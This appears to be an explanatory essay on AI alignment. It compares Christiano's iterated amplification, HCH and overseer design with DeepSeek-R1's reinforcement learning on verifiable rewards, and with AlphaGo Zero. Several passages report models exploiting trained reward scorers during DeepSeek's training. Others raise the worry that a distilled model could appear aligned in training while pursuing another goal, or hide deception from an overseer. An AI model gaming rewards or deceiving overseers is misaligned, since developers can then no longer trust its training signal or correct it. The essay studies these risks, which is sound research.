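# Reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards, and what they show about iterated amplification

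## Iterated amplification and the question that reasoning models raise

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks whose results no human can judge directly. A person works on a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, and together they reach a better answer than one copy would give alone. The developers then train the model to give that better answer by itself, and repeat the process with the improved model. Paul Christiano developed the idea, partly while at OpenAI. Many writers call it iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

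Reasoning models are language models that write out long working, called a chain of thought, before answering. The best-known early examples are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. These models became strong at mathematics and programming through a training loop much like amplification, in which the model uses more computation to reach better answers and training makes it more likely to reach them again. But their reward comes from a program that checks the final answer, and Christiano meant amplification for tasks where nobody can write such a program. So it is not obvious what, if anything, we can learn about his proposal from their success.

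### Tasks without a training signal

To train a model, developers need a signal that measures how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In a game of Go, a program can determine who won. For driving a car "well", the signal has to come from a person, who can demonstrate good driving or rate what the car does. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy, designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, are too complex for a single person to do well, or to take in enough of the situation to judge whether a machine has done them well.

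Waiting for long-term outcomes is a poor way to train a model. Data on the long-term health of a transit system, for example, take about ten years to arrive, which is far too slow to learn from. In practice, developers use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A model trained hard to raise satisfaction scores may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

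Amplification is meant to provide a training signal for such tasks without a proxy. It rests on the assumptions that people can split a task they cannot do as a whole into smaller parts, and that they can do very small parts unaided. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates both with network security. A person who cannot defend a whole network can still split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The same person can also decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If both assumptions hold, human judgments on small tasks can be combined into a training signal for large ones.

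### One question through one round

The method has two main parts, a human expert, H, and a model, X, that learns to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the system in which H and several copies of X work on a problem together. One of their examples, comparing two designs for a public transit system, shows what happens in a round.

1. The question Q comes up in training: which of the two designs is better?
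2. H does not try to answer it outright. H asks a smaller question that would help, for instance which design would be more useful to the city.
3. A copy of X answers. H then asks which design costs less in total, and after that what risks each design carries, and a separate copy of X answers each time.
4. H reads the answers and decides on a final answer, A. Suppose the copies report that one design serves more people and the other is much cheaper. H then has to judge whether the extra service is worth the money.
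5. Training adjusts X so that, given Q alone, it produces A directly, with no subquestions and no help from H.

Items 2 to 4 are the amplification step, which uses many calls to a model, or more thinking time, to get a better answer than one quick call gives. Item 5 is the distillation step, in which the model learns to give the slower system's answers directly.

Having a person answer every question would be too expensive, so the actual algorithm includes a second model, H′, that learns to imitate H. Four processes run at the same time. H answers some questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion and final answer. H′ trains on those records. H′ also stands in for H and works with X to produce question-and-answer pairs in bulk. X trains on those pairs. H′ only has to learn to pick subquestions and combine answers, but it needs continual retraining because X's answers keep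 changing.

At the start X answers at random, so the only good answers are those H can give alone. X learns to copy these. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into pieces that X can handle. X learns those answers too, and the process repeats with harder questions. In the transit case, "which design is more useful?" is itself a training question, which H splits into questions about the needs each design serves, its likely capacity, and its delays and waiting times. As X gets better at those, its answer about usefulness improves, and so does the answer to Q. Each round splits a question only once, and the depth of the decomposition builds up over training.

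The training questions therefore have to cover every subquestion H might ask, as well as the questions people care about. But the way H splits a question can be clumsy. Christiano and colleagues only need the group to do better than a single copy, and they say that even a 10% improvement would give X something useful to learn from. The finished model also doesn't have to reason the way H did. Training uses only the final answer and discards the steps that led to it, so the model may find shortcuts that treat the question as a whole.

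Item 4 of the procedure matters most for a comparison with reasoning models. A good answer to the transit question is defined only by how H weighs service against cost, and X is supposed to learn that weighing along with the skill. The 2018 experiments did not test whether X does this, because they used five toy problems with a hand-written program in the role of H.

### HCH and the overseer

Suppose distillation worked perfectly, so that each new model matched the group it learned from. The first useful model would be as good as H working alone. The next would be as good as H with k assistants, each as good as H alone, where k is the number of subquestions per question. After n rounds, the model would match a tree of 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ people, each doing a small piece of the work. With k = 3 and n = 10, the tree would have 29,524 people.

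If the tree is infinitely deep, the result is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a human answering questions with the help of copies of the same human, each of whom has the same kind of help. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of the amplification step. A model that matched HCH would gain nothing from another round, because giving a human access to HCH produces HCH again. Nobody could build HCH, since reaching it by imitation would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time.

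HCH is still useful because it turns vague worries about amplification into questions about a definite object. One question is whether a huge tree of people, each seeing only a fragment of the problem, would give answers that the person at the top would endorse. On Hubinger's account, that depends on which people are in the tree and what policy they follow, and some of them might carry out a bad policy by accident or on purpose. Another question is whether the tree would be capable enough. If some problems can be solved only by a flash of insight that no division of labour can reproduce, HCH will fail on them, and so will a model trained to approximate it.

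The overseer is the human, model or combination of the two whose judgments supply the training signal. When a company trains a chatbot on people's ratings, the overseer is a person. In amplification it is the whole group, Amplifyᴴ(X), which includes copies of X and so gets stronger whenever X does. This is how the proposal tries to keep supervision from falling behind the system being supervised, but it doesn't guarantee success. Hubinger points out that a model may overtake the group it imitates by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and he thinks it will have to if the method is to be practical to run. Even an overseer stronger than the model might miss deception if deception is easier to hide than to find.

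### Why the two loops look alike

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, a program called the verifier checks each of the model's answers, and the result determines the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason this way. It was rewarded for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format, with no constraint on the content of its reasoning.

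This looks like amplification. A model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers uses extra computation to do better than it would by answering immediately, and training on the successful attempts puts some of that gain back into the model. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) adds another parallel by citing DeepSeek-R1's planning and self-correction as evidence that developers can train models to break tasks into subtasks, which is H's role in amplification.

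Writers who use the same vocabulary disagree about how closely the training of reasoning models resembles iterated amplification. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario with technical notes, defines amplification as spending more resources on a model M₀, by letting it think longer or running many copies, and distillation as training a new model M₁ to get the same results faster. According to its notes, early versions of this process have worked for years on mathematics and coding. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats iterated distillation and amplification of language models as something that may become possible, and mentions the reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1 only as a further stage to add. OpenAI has not settled the question by publishing how it trained o1, so *o1 a technical primer* reconstructs the method from a few sentences in the announcement.

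The broad definition in *AI 2027* leaves out the human who decides what counts as a good answer. The 2018 notation for the amplified system was Amplifyᴴ(X), where H is that human, while *AI 2027* writes Amp(M₀). Something still has to judge the answers, and *AI 2027* notes that techniques for amplifying models often rely on some "ground truth signal of accuracy". Christiano and colleagues had anticipated this case. They wrote that with an external measure of quality, nobody would need a human to propose a way of splitting the question, and an AI could simply search for whatever worked best. That is a fair description of RLVR, written more than six years before DeepSeek-R1, but they offered it as the situation in which their method has no purpose.

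The important difference between iterated amplification and RLVR is the source of the reward, not the learning algorithm. The 2018 experiments trained X by imitation, and RLVR uses reinforcement learning, but the 2018 paper predicts that many important applications would train X to maximize a reward based on the judgments of Amplifyᴴ(X). The two training loops would then be almost the same, except that amplification would get its reward from a group that changes as the model improves, whereas RLVR gets it from a fixed program that has the answer.

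### Three ways RLVR could bear on amplification

People who say that reasoning models vindicate amplification, or that they have made it obsolete, may have quite different claims in mind.

One claim that iterated amplification relies on is that a model can become more capable round after round by learning from the results of its own longer efforts, without stalling or accumulating errors. If RLVR shows this kind of loop working at scale, it lends the claim some support, but how much depends on where the improvement comes from. Extra thinking may produce better answers that the model then learns from, in which case the result could carry over to a loop with a human in it. The improvement may instead come mostly from the verifier discarding the many bad attempts and keeping the few good ones. The result would then be little evidence about a loop that has no verifier.

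Whether the loop keeps a model aligned is a separate question. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* roughly defines alignment as "trying to actually help its operator", and a system can be good at its task without it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) illustrates the difference with a game in which an aligned but weak player tries to win and may lose, while a capable but poorly aligned player achieves something in the game other than winning. Amplification was always meant to produce an AI that, as *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* puts it, stays aligned with the user's interests and still performs as well as the best systems. Either amplification or distillation could lose the alignment. Copies of X that each mean well might together give answers that H would reject on reflection, and a distilled model might match the group's answers in training while pursuing a different goal.

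RLVR seems a weak test of this, because the check on a mathematics problem covers only whether the number is right, not anything else the operator wants. A model trained on such checks might become excellent at the arithmetic in the transit comparison and learn nothing about how much money a given level of service is worth. DeepSeek evidently did not expect helpfulness to follow from correct answers, since *DeepSeek-R1* reports separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

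The claim that RLVR has made amplification unnecessary is separate from the claim that it has made amplification uncompetitive. Amplification would be unnecessary if skills that a model learns on checkable problems carried over to uncheckable ones, or if developers found ways to check nearly everything. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* gives reason to doubt that either has happened. It reports that open-ended tasks remain difficult because reliable rewards are harder to obtain and human supervision cannot keep pace with what models produce. This is roughly the problem that iterated amplification was proposed to solve in 2018.

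Amplification would be uncompetitive if it cost too much or produced weaker models. Hubinger calls the first concern training competitiveness, which is whether a leading developer could use the method without losing its lead. He calls the second performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. DeepSeek's engineers skipped the usual training on human examples because they suspected that reasoning patterns defined by humans hold a model back. If they are right in general, a method that starts from the way a human splits a question may be at a disadvantage wherever a verifier exists. It could still be the only method available for the transit system, but developers might neglect it because mathematics and code bring faster returns.

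## How reasoning models are trained on checkable answers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has described how it trained its reasoning models in enough detail to follow step by step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason using only reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages that made its output readable and made it more useful in general conversation. DeepSeek published a first version of this account in January 2025, an article in *Nature* with a long supplement, and a revision in January 2026. Some figures differ between these versions.

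### One training step

The supplement to the *Nature* article *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reproduces a competition problem that developers can use to train a model without a worked solution. Positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²) over k from 1 to n. The task is to find the one n for which Sₙ is a whole number. Some geometry gives Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289), which is whole only when n = 12. To train a model on this problem, developers only have to store the question and the number 12.

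The step starts with a prompt, placed in a template with instructions to write the reasoning first and the answer second, each inside its own pair of markers. The model then generates a group of responses to that prompt. The responses differ because sampling is random. One might find the geometry at once, while another tests small values of n or makes an algebra mistake. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek drew 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 per step.

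The verifier then extracts each final answer and compares it with 12. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Because the verifier ignores the reasoning, a lucky guess earns as much as a careful derivation. For a programming problem, the verifier runs the submitted code against hidden tests. DeepSeek adds an equally weighted format reward when the model puts its reasoning inside the required markers.

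Last comes the update to the model's weights. DeepSeek uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others in its group. If rᵢ is the reward of response i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Take a group of 8 responses with 2 correct, and leave the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. (DeepSeek writes only "std"; dividing by 7 instead of 8 in the variance would give about +1.62 and −0.54.)

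The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A correct response therefore has a larger effect when it is rare. If 1 response out of 8 is correct, it gets +2.65. If 7 out of 8 are correct, each of them gets +0.38 and the incorrect one gets −2.65. The advantage applies to the whole response, so if a chain of thought includes two pages on a dead end before reaching the correct answer, training reinforces the dead end too.

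Two further terms keep the update under control. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the model had changed by the time it trained on the later batches. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the response's probability under the current model to its probability when sampled. It also caps the ratio, so that the objective stops rewarding increases beyond a set point. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage the cap was loose, at 11 times the original probability. The other term is a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slows the drift but doesn't keep the model close to its starting point.

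The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written response. That is hard for a long chain of thought, since the model may later contradict what it has written so far. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as the baseline. A rule scores the responses, and only the baseline comes from the group, so Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* is misleading when it describes the model as scoring its own attempts. A model that judged its own answers would be closer to amplification, where copies of the model are part of the overseer.

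### When every response is wrong

If all 8 responses are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Each numerator in the formula and the standard deviation are then 0, and an implementation has to treat 0/0 as no advantage. The model therefore learns nothing from the group about how to solve the problem. The same happens when all 8 are correct. Responses in an all-wrong group can still earn different format rewards, but the model then learns only about layout.

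Empty groups are common on hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail all 16 attempts in a group about 85% of the time. It can learn from the remaining 15% of groups, but a model that never succeeds learns nothing however long the training runs.

In amplification, the human H supplies the first good answers. In RLVR, the verifier holds the right answer but uses it only for grading, so the model has to find a successful attempt by itself. The results therefore depend heavily on the starting model. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on its main mathematics test, and both began to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Size isn't the only factor, because a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics later reached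 22.3% on the same test through this kind of training, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally tuned version of the same model.

According to the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek's base model had seen much mathematics and code, and could already generate plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to pick out and strengthen. Some web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not include these on purpose. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds ability or mostly selects what the base model already has, partly because, as Wen, Liu and Zheng (2025) note, some models improve at pass@1 without improving at pass@k for larger k.

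### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model with no instruction tuning. The training questions all had answers that a rule could check. They included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 competition programming problems, 8,000 bug fixes from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, so the mathematics training covered only problems with answers short enough to compare.

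Some of the checks were hard to build. The original tests were not public for 7,655 programming problems that DeepSeek collected to prepare R1's training data, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs to generate test cases. DeepSeek then threw out tests that known correct solutions failed, and kept sets of tests that caught known incorrect ones. This worked because programmers had already submitted both correct and incorrect solutions. No comparable set of known right and wrong answers exists for a question such as which of two transit systems a city should build.

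The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The January 2026 revision gives the same starting score but a final score of 77.9%, matching the *Nature* supplement. Both versions report a score of 86.7% when the model answers each question many times and its most common answer counts. The revision mentions a sharp rise at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words), so the higher final score may come from a longer run. The average human contestant scored 37.8%.

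R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, although the reward did not favor length. Its accuracy improved most on hard problems. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy at the hardest of five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy at the easier levels reached 90% or more early and stayed there.

The R1-Zero run took 10,400 steps, which at 512 responses per step makes about 5.3 million graded attempts. DeepSeek puts the computing cost at $202,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and not counting the base model. Training did not stall or collapse, which supports the claim that a model can keep improving by learning from its own longer efforts. But a verifier checked every attempt against a known answer, so the run avoided the risk that small errors of judgment in one round would feed into the next round's judgments.

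### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 in four stages.

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long, readable chains of thought. Most began as R1-Zero outputs with correct answers, which people and other models then rewrote in a conversational style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards again, adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a separate test on a smaller model, this language reward slightly lowered coding performance, but DeepSeek kept it for readability.
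3. It sampled many responses from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 of them together with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.
4. It ran reinforcement learning once more, this time on reasoning problems and general requests together. For the general requests, the reward came from trained models that score helpfulness and safety.

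DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. The table gives percentages from the January 2026 revision. IF-Eval measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, and in AlpacaEval 2.0 another language model compares answers to open-ended requests.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rule-based reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
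| R1-Dev1 | Readable chains of thought | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | Rule-based reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the most useful for judging whether training on checkable problems carries over to other tasks. It raised the AIME score by 15 points. On two tests of open-ended answers, the AlpacaEval score rose by less than 6 points and the Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. DeepSeek concludes that this kind of training has limited influence on tests of what users prefer. This is evidence against the idea that verifiable rewards have made amplification unnecessary, but it comes from one model from early 2025, and these tests measure presentation as well as judgment.

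The large rise in the last row also calls for caution. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness scorer on judgments that another of its models made using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, and R1's Arena-Hard score then rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The gain may reflect both real helpfulness and skill at writing answers that a language model rates highly when it judges in that format.

### Why DeepSeek kept to rules

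DeepSeek chose not to train a neural network to score responses on reasoning tasks, although companies do this when they train chatbots on human ratings. It had seen models exploit such scorers during long runs, and retraining a scorer to keep up takes computing power and complicates the process. In DeepSeek's own example, the score from the helpfulness scorer kept rising during training while the model's performance on programming problems fell.

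DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each step of a chain of thought, but dropped them for three reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and people cannot label enough steps. Finally, the model being trained can exploit a trained step-scorer, as it can any other trained scorer. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search. The labelling problem is relevant to amplification, which relies on people being able to judge small pieces of work. DeepSeek does not deny that they can, but it doubts that anyone can supply enough of these judgments for reinforcement learning.

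Of the methods DeepSeek abandoned, its use of Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, most resembled amplification because it alternated slow search with training on the results. DeepSeek had the model break its answer into parts, then searched over ways to continue each part, using a value model to estimate how promising each continuation was. It then trained both models on what the search found. But text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and when DeepSeek limited their number, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, so the system never improved itself through this loop as AlphaGo did.

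DeepSeek says these failures do not show that the approaches cannot work. They are a mild warning for amplification, because a loop that explicitly splits up problems did worse than one that only sampled whole answers and graded them. But the tasks had a reliable grader, and no human chose how to split the problems.

DeepSeek skipped human demonstrations in R1-Zero partly because it thought a model would learn the wrong thing from them. People who write out a solution tend to leave out the checking and rethinking that got them there. A model that copies what they wrote may never learn to catch its own mistakes.

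### Copying R1 into smaller models

DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller open models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

This is distillation in the usual machine-learning sense, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Iterated amplification uses the same word for a different process, in which X learns from a group that includes copies of itself. R1's small copies learn from a finished model that they did not help produce, and they never help train a better one. They also learn R1's long chains of thought, so although they are smaller, they still need to think at length before answering.

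R1's third stage is a little closer to iterated amplification, because it trains the base model on selected outputs from an improved model that was itself trained from that base. Even so, the training targets include the full reasoning, and the outputs are selected by checking whether they are correct.

The small models show that a model can learn far more, with less computation, by imitating a stronger reasoner than by trial and error, which would help amplification's distillation step. But the small models imitated examples that DeepSeek had already filtered for correctness, and the 32-billion-parameter model still scored below R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek expects that going beyond human ability may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

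### What is known about o1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, four months before the first DeepSeek account, and disclosed much less than DeepSeek did. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. The model's accuracy rose smoothly with more training and with more time to think when answering. OpenAI says the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one fails. The announcement does not describe the training questions or what the model was rewarded for.

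The scores reported for o1 are similar to DeepSeek's. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of problems with one answer per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model. It reached 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers to each problem. So OpenAI had a trained scorer that worked well on mathematics, but the company mentions using it only to select answers from a finished model. It is unknown whether a similar scorer also supplied rewards during training.

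*o1 a technical primer* infers that reinforcement learning made o1 better at searching within its own chain of thought, by trying ideas and abandoning the bad ones, and that o1 runs no separate search algorithm. R1 later made this more plausible, because DeepSeek trained it with rule-based rewards and no tree search, and its 79.8% on AIME 2024 roughly matched the 79.2% of a later version of o1. This shows that such a recipe is enough to reach o1's level on this test, but not that OpenAI used it, so arguments about amplification that depend on how reasoning models learn are better supported if they rely on R1.

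### Rewards beyond strict checks

R1's training already went somewhat beyond exact matching. The 600,000 reasoning examples DeepSeek collected included questions whose answers a simple rule could not compare. For some of these, a language model judged whether the new answer agreed with the reference answer. The *Nature* supplement describes this as a robust defence against reward hacking when the right answer is a phrase or a sentence, but much less useful for long or open-ended writing. This method still requires a correct answer for each question.

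Helpfulness can't be checked against an answer key, so DeepSeek trained one of its scorers on a model's judgments. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, compared each pair of responses four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs with a clear winner. The scorer then learned from 66,000 such pairs to rate a response in one pass. This may be the part of R1's training that most resembles amplification, since the scorer learns to reproduce the result of several slow judgments in a single fast one. However, DeepSeek did this only once, included no human among the judges, and didn't split the question into parts. For safety, DeepSeek trained another scorer on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

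DeepSeek used preference rewards from these scorers only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer use led the model to exploit them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that even this limited use was feasible only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

The January 2026 revision of *DeepSeek-R1* makes the same distinction. It predicts that machines will surpass people at any task a verifier can evaluate, however complex the task is for humans. For tasks such as writing, it calls scaling up pure reinforcement learning an open challenge, and reports that DeepSeek instead used human-written training data and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The choice between two transit systems also lacks such a verifier. A language model could be used to compare the recommendations,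 but DeepSeek trusted that kind of reward for only 400 steps.

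## Longer thinking compared with the amplification step

In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without human games. It used a lot of computation to choose each move, then trained a neural network to predict the choice. A day later, Christiano published a short post arguing that iterated amplification could work the same way. Comparing RLVR with AlphaGo Zero helps show which part of RLVR, if any, is an amplification step.

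### How AlphaGo Zero improves on its own moves

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network that takes a board position and produces both p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of how likely the current player is to win.

To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead 1,600 times from the current position. Each time, it follows a line of moves that have done well so far, that have high probability under p, or that it has rarely tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of the line, and the search uses that value to update its estimate of every move in that line. The search visits promising moves more often, and the visit counts become a new set of move probabilities. Moves chosen using these probabilities are usually much stronger than those chosen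 using p, so Silver and colleagues call the search a policy improvement operator, a procedure that takes in a policy and returns a better one.

The program plays both sides this way until the game ends. Training then moves p toward the search's probabilities and v toward the actual winner, and the updated network guides the next round of searches. Starting from random weights, the first version played 4.9 million games in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best human players.

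The network without search never became as strong as the full program. After a longer run of 40 days, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network playing the move it rated highest, without any search, had 3,055. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games, so a gap of 2,130 is very large. The network alone was still nearly as strong as the 2015 AlphaGo, which needed search to reach 3,144.

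In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano treats p as the model, the search as the amplification step, and training p to predict the search as the distillation step. Improving p also improves the search, so p "chases this moving target". For problems other than Go, he suggests two substitutes for the search. A model could split a question into pieces and answer each one, as in the transit example, or it could think longer by updating a "cognitive workspace" many times. A chain of thought is close to that workspace, since the same network runs once for every token, reading what it has written so far and adding to it.

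Christiano's description of AlphaGo Zero wrongly says that the search uses a rollout, a quick game played to the end to see who wins. A LessWrong user, fig, later pointed out in *fig's shortform* that AlphaGo Zero has no rollouts. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, list this among the differences from earlier versions. Rollouts would give every search some outside evidence about who wins. AlphaGo Zero's search instead relies mainly on the network's own estimates, and the outside evidence arrives later, when the finished games train v. This makes the search more like amplification than he claimed, because the extra thinking relies mostly on learned judgment.

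### Converging on a fixed point

Christiano used the comparison to argue for a different way of building powerful systems. Reinforcement learning optimizes a reward function, and it isn't clear where to get one that captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero, as he describes it, repeatedly applies an improvement operator and converges on its fixed point, a policy the operator no longer changes. If someone found an operator that improved a policy while keeping it aligned, the same loop could produce a powerful, aligned policy. HCH is the fixed point he had in mind for a human working with copies of a model.

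This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because ordinary reinforcement learning can also be described as a loop that amplifies and then distills. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (2020) splits REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, into an improvement operator, which produces a better policy, and a projection, which finds the nearest policy that the model can represent. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) gives improvement operators for several other algorithms, including PPO. The description is therefore too general to distinguish RLVR from Christiano's proposal. The important difference is in the information that the operator uses to improve the policy.

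AlphaGo Zero's operator gets its information from the rules of Go. When Christiano republished the post in 2019, Charlie Steiner commented that someone eventually wins each game, which keeps the network's estimates from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the motivation for the experiments published in 2018.

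Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked whether amplification isn't also grounded, since the human at the bottom of the tree answers with no help. Steiner agreed that this is true of gathering training data, but replied that a simulated game of Go produces a winner even if both players move at random. Steiner's reply seems right. In the transit question, a person can answer the smallest subquestions reliably, but if H combines the answers badly, no final result will reveal the mistake. RLVR is like AlphaGo Zero in this respect, because even a nonsensical chain of thought ends in an answer that the verifier can mark right or wrong.

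A comment on *Capability amplification* argues that anyone with an efficient way to turn a weak policy into a stronger one could start from a network with random weights and apply it repeatedly until the whole problem was solved. AlphaGo Zero did this for Go, which was possible because the rules determine the score of any game, however badly played. Neither RLVR nor amplification could start from random weights alone, because RLVR needs a capable base model and amplification needs H.

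### Whether the extra thinking preserves alignment

Christiano's argument depends on an operator that preserves alignment. He thought that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that "think longer" might. If a policy already "wants" to be aligned, in some sense, more time to think may make it both smarter and more aligned. When Gurkenglas asked how anyone knows that tree search doesn't preserve alignment, a commenter named Ofer answered that the search maximizes whatever function it is given, so if that function imperfectly captures what people want, maximizing it hard enough will produce outcomes they don't want.

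RLVR partly resembles both of Christiano's cases. When somebody uses R1, the model thinks longer about a request, with no score to maximize. During training, however, a very simple goal, such as ending with the number 12, determines which thoughts become more likely. R1's success is therefore poor evidence about whether thinking longer makes a model more aligned. A better experiment would be to give an already helpful model more time, with no further training, and see whether people who have studied a question like the transit one come to prefer its longer answers.

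Evidence from Go cannot settle the question either. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, notes that people judge a Go program only by whether it wins, which hides the difference between capability and alignment. His example of a capable but badly aligned player is a tree search guided by a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily.

Mennen thinks AlphaGo Zero has a mild version of this problem. If v overrates a bad position, the search will favor moves that lead to it. But the positions that follow will keep turning out worse than v predicted, and training will correct v. He concludes that the search raises both capability and alignment, and that training p to imitate the search loses some of both, but less than the search gained. On his account, some loss of alignment in the distillation step of iterated amplification is also acceptable, provided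 that the next amplification step corrects the problems it causes.

The Elo ratings support only part of this conclusion, because they measure only winning. Mennen's condition is still useful for examining other training loops, by asking what would correct a given error. In Go, the results of games correct errors. In amplification, H has to notice that a copy of X has begun to answer badly, which is hard if the bad answers look good. In RLVR, the verifier catches wrong final answers at every step, but if training on mathematics made a model worse at weighing the cost of a transit system against its service, nothing in the loop would detect this.

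Ofer doubted the distillation step for another reason. He argued that an arbitrary supervised learning step is not safe even when it imitates a safe system, and he considered this the hardest part of the approach. AlphaGo Zero's distillation worked, but nobody needed to know what the network had learned besides good moves.

### The target that a verifier defines

In amplification, X learns to match the answers of Amplifyᴴ(X), whatever those are. For RLVR, a short calculation gives the target. On a prompt x, training with a penalty for drifting from a reference model tries to maximize

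E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is 1 if response y passes the check and 0 if it fails, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the two differ, by averaging log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this expression, a standard result that *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) restates, is

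π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

A failing response has r = 0, so its weight is multiplied by 1. The weight of a passing response is multiplied by exp(1/β), and all the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. If the reference model passes a fraction p of the time, the target passes with probability

p·exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p·exp(1/β))

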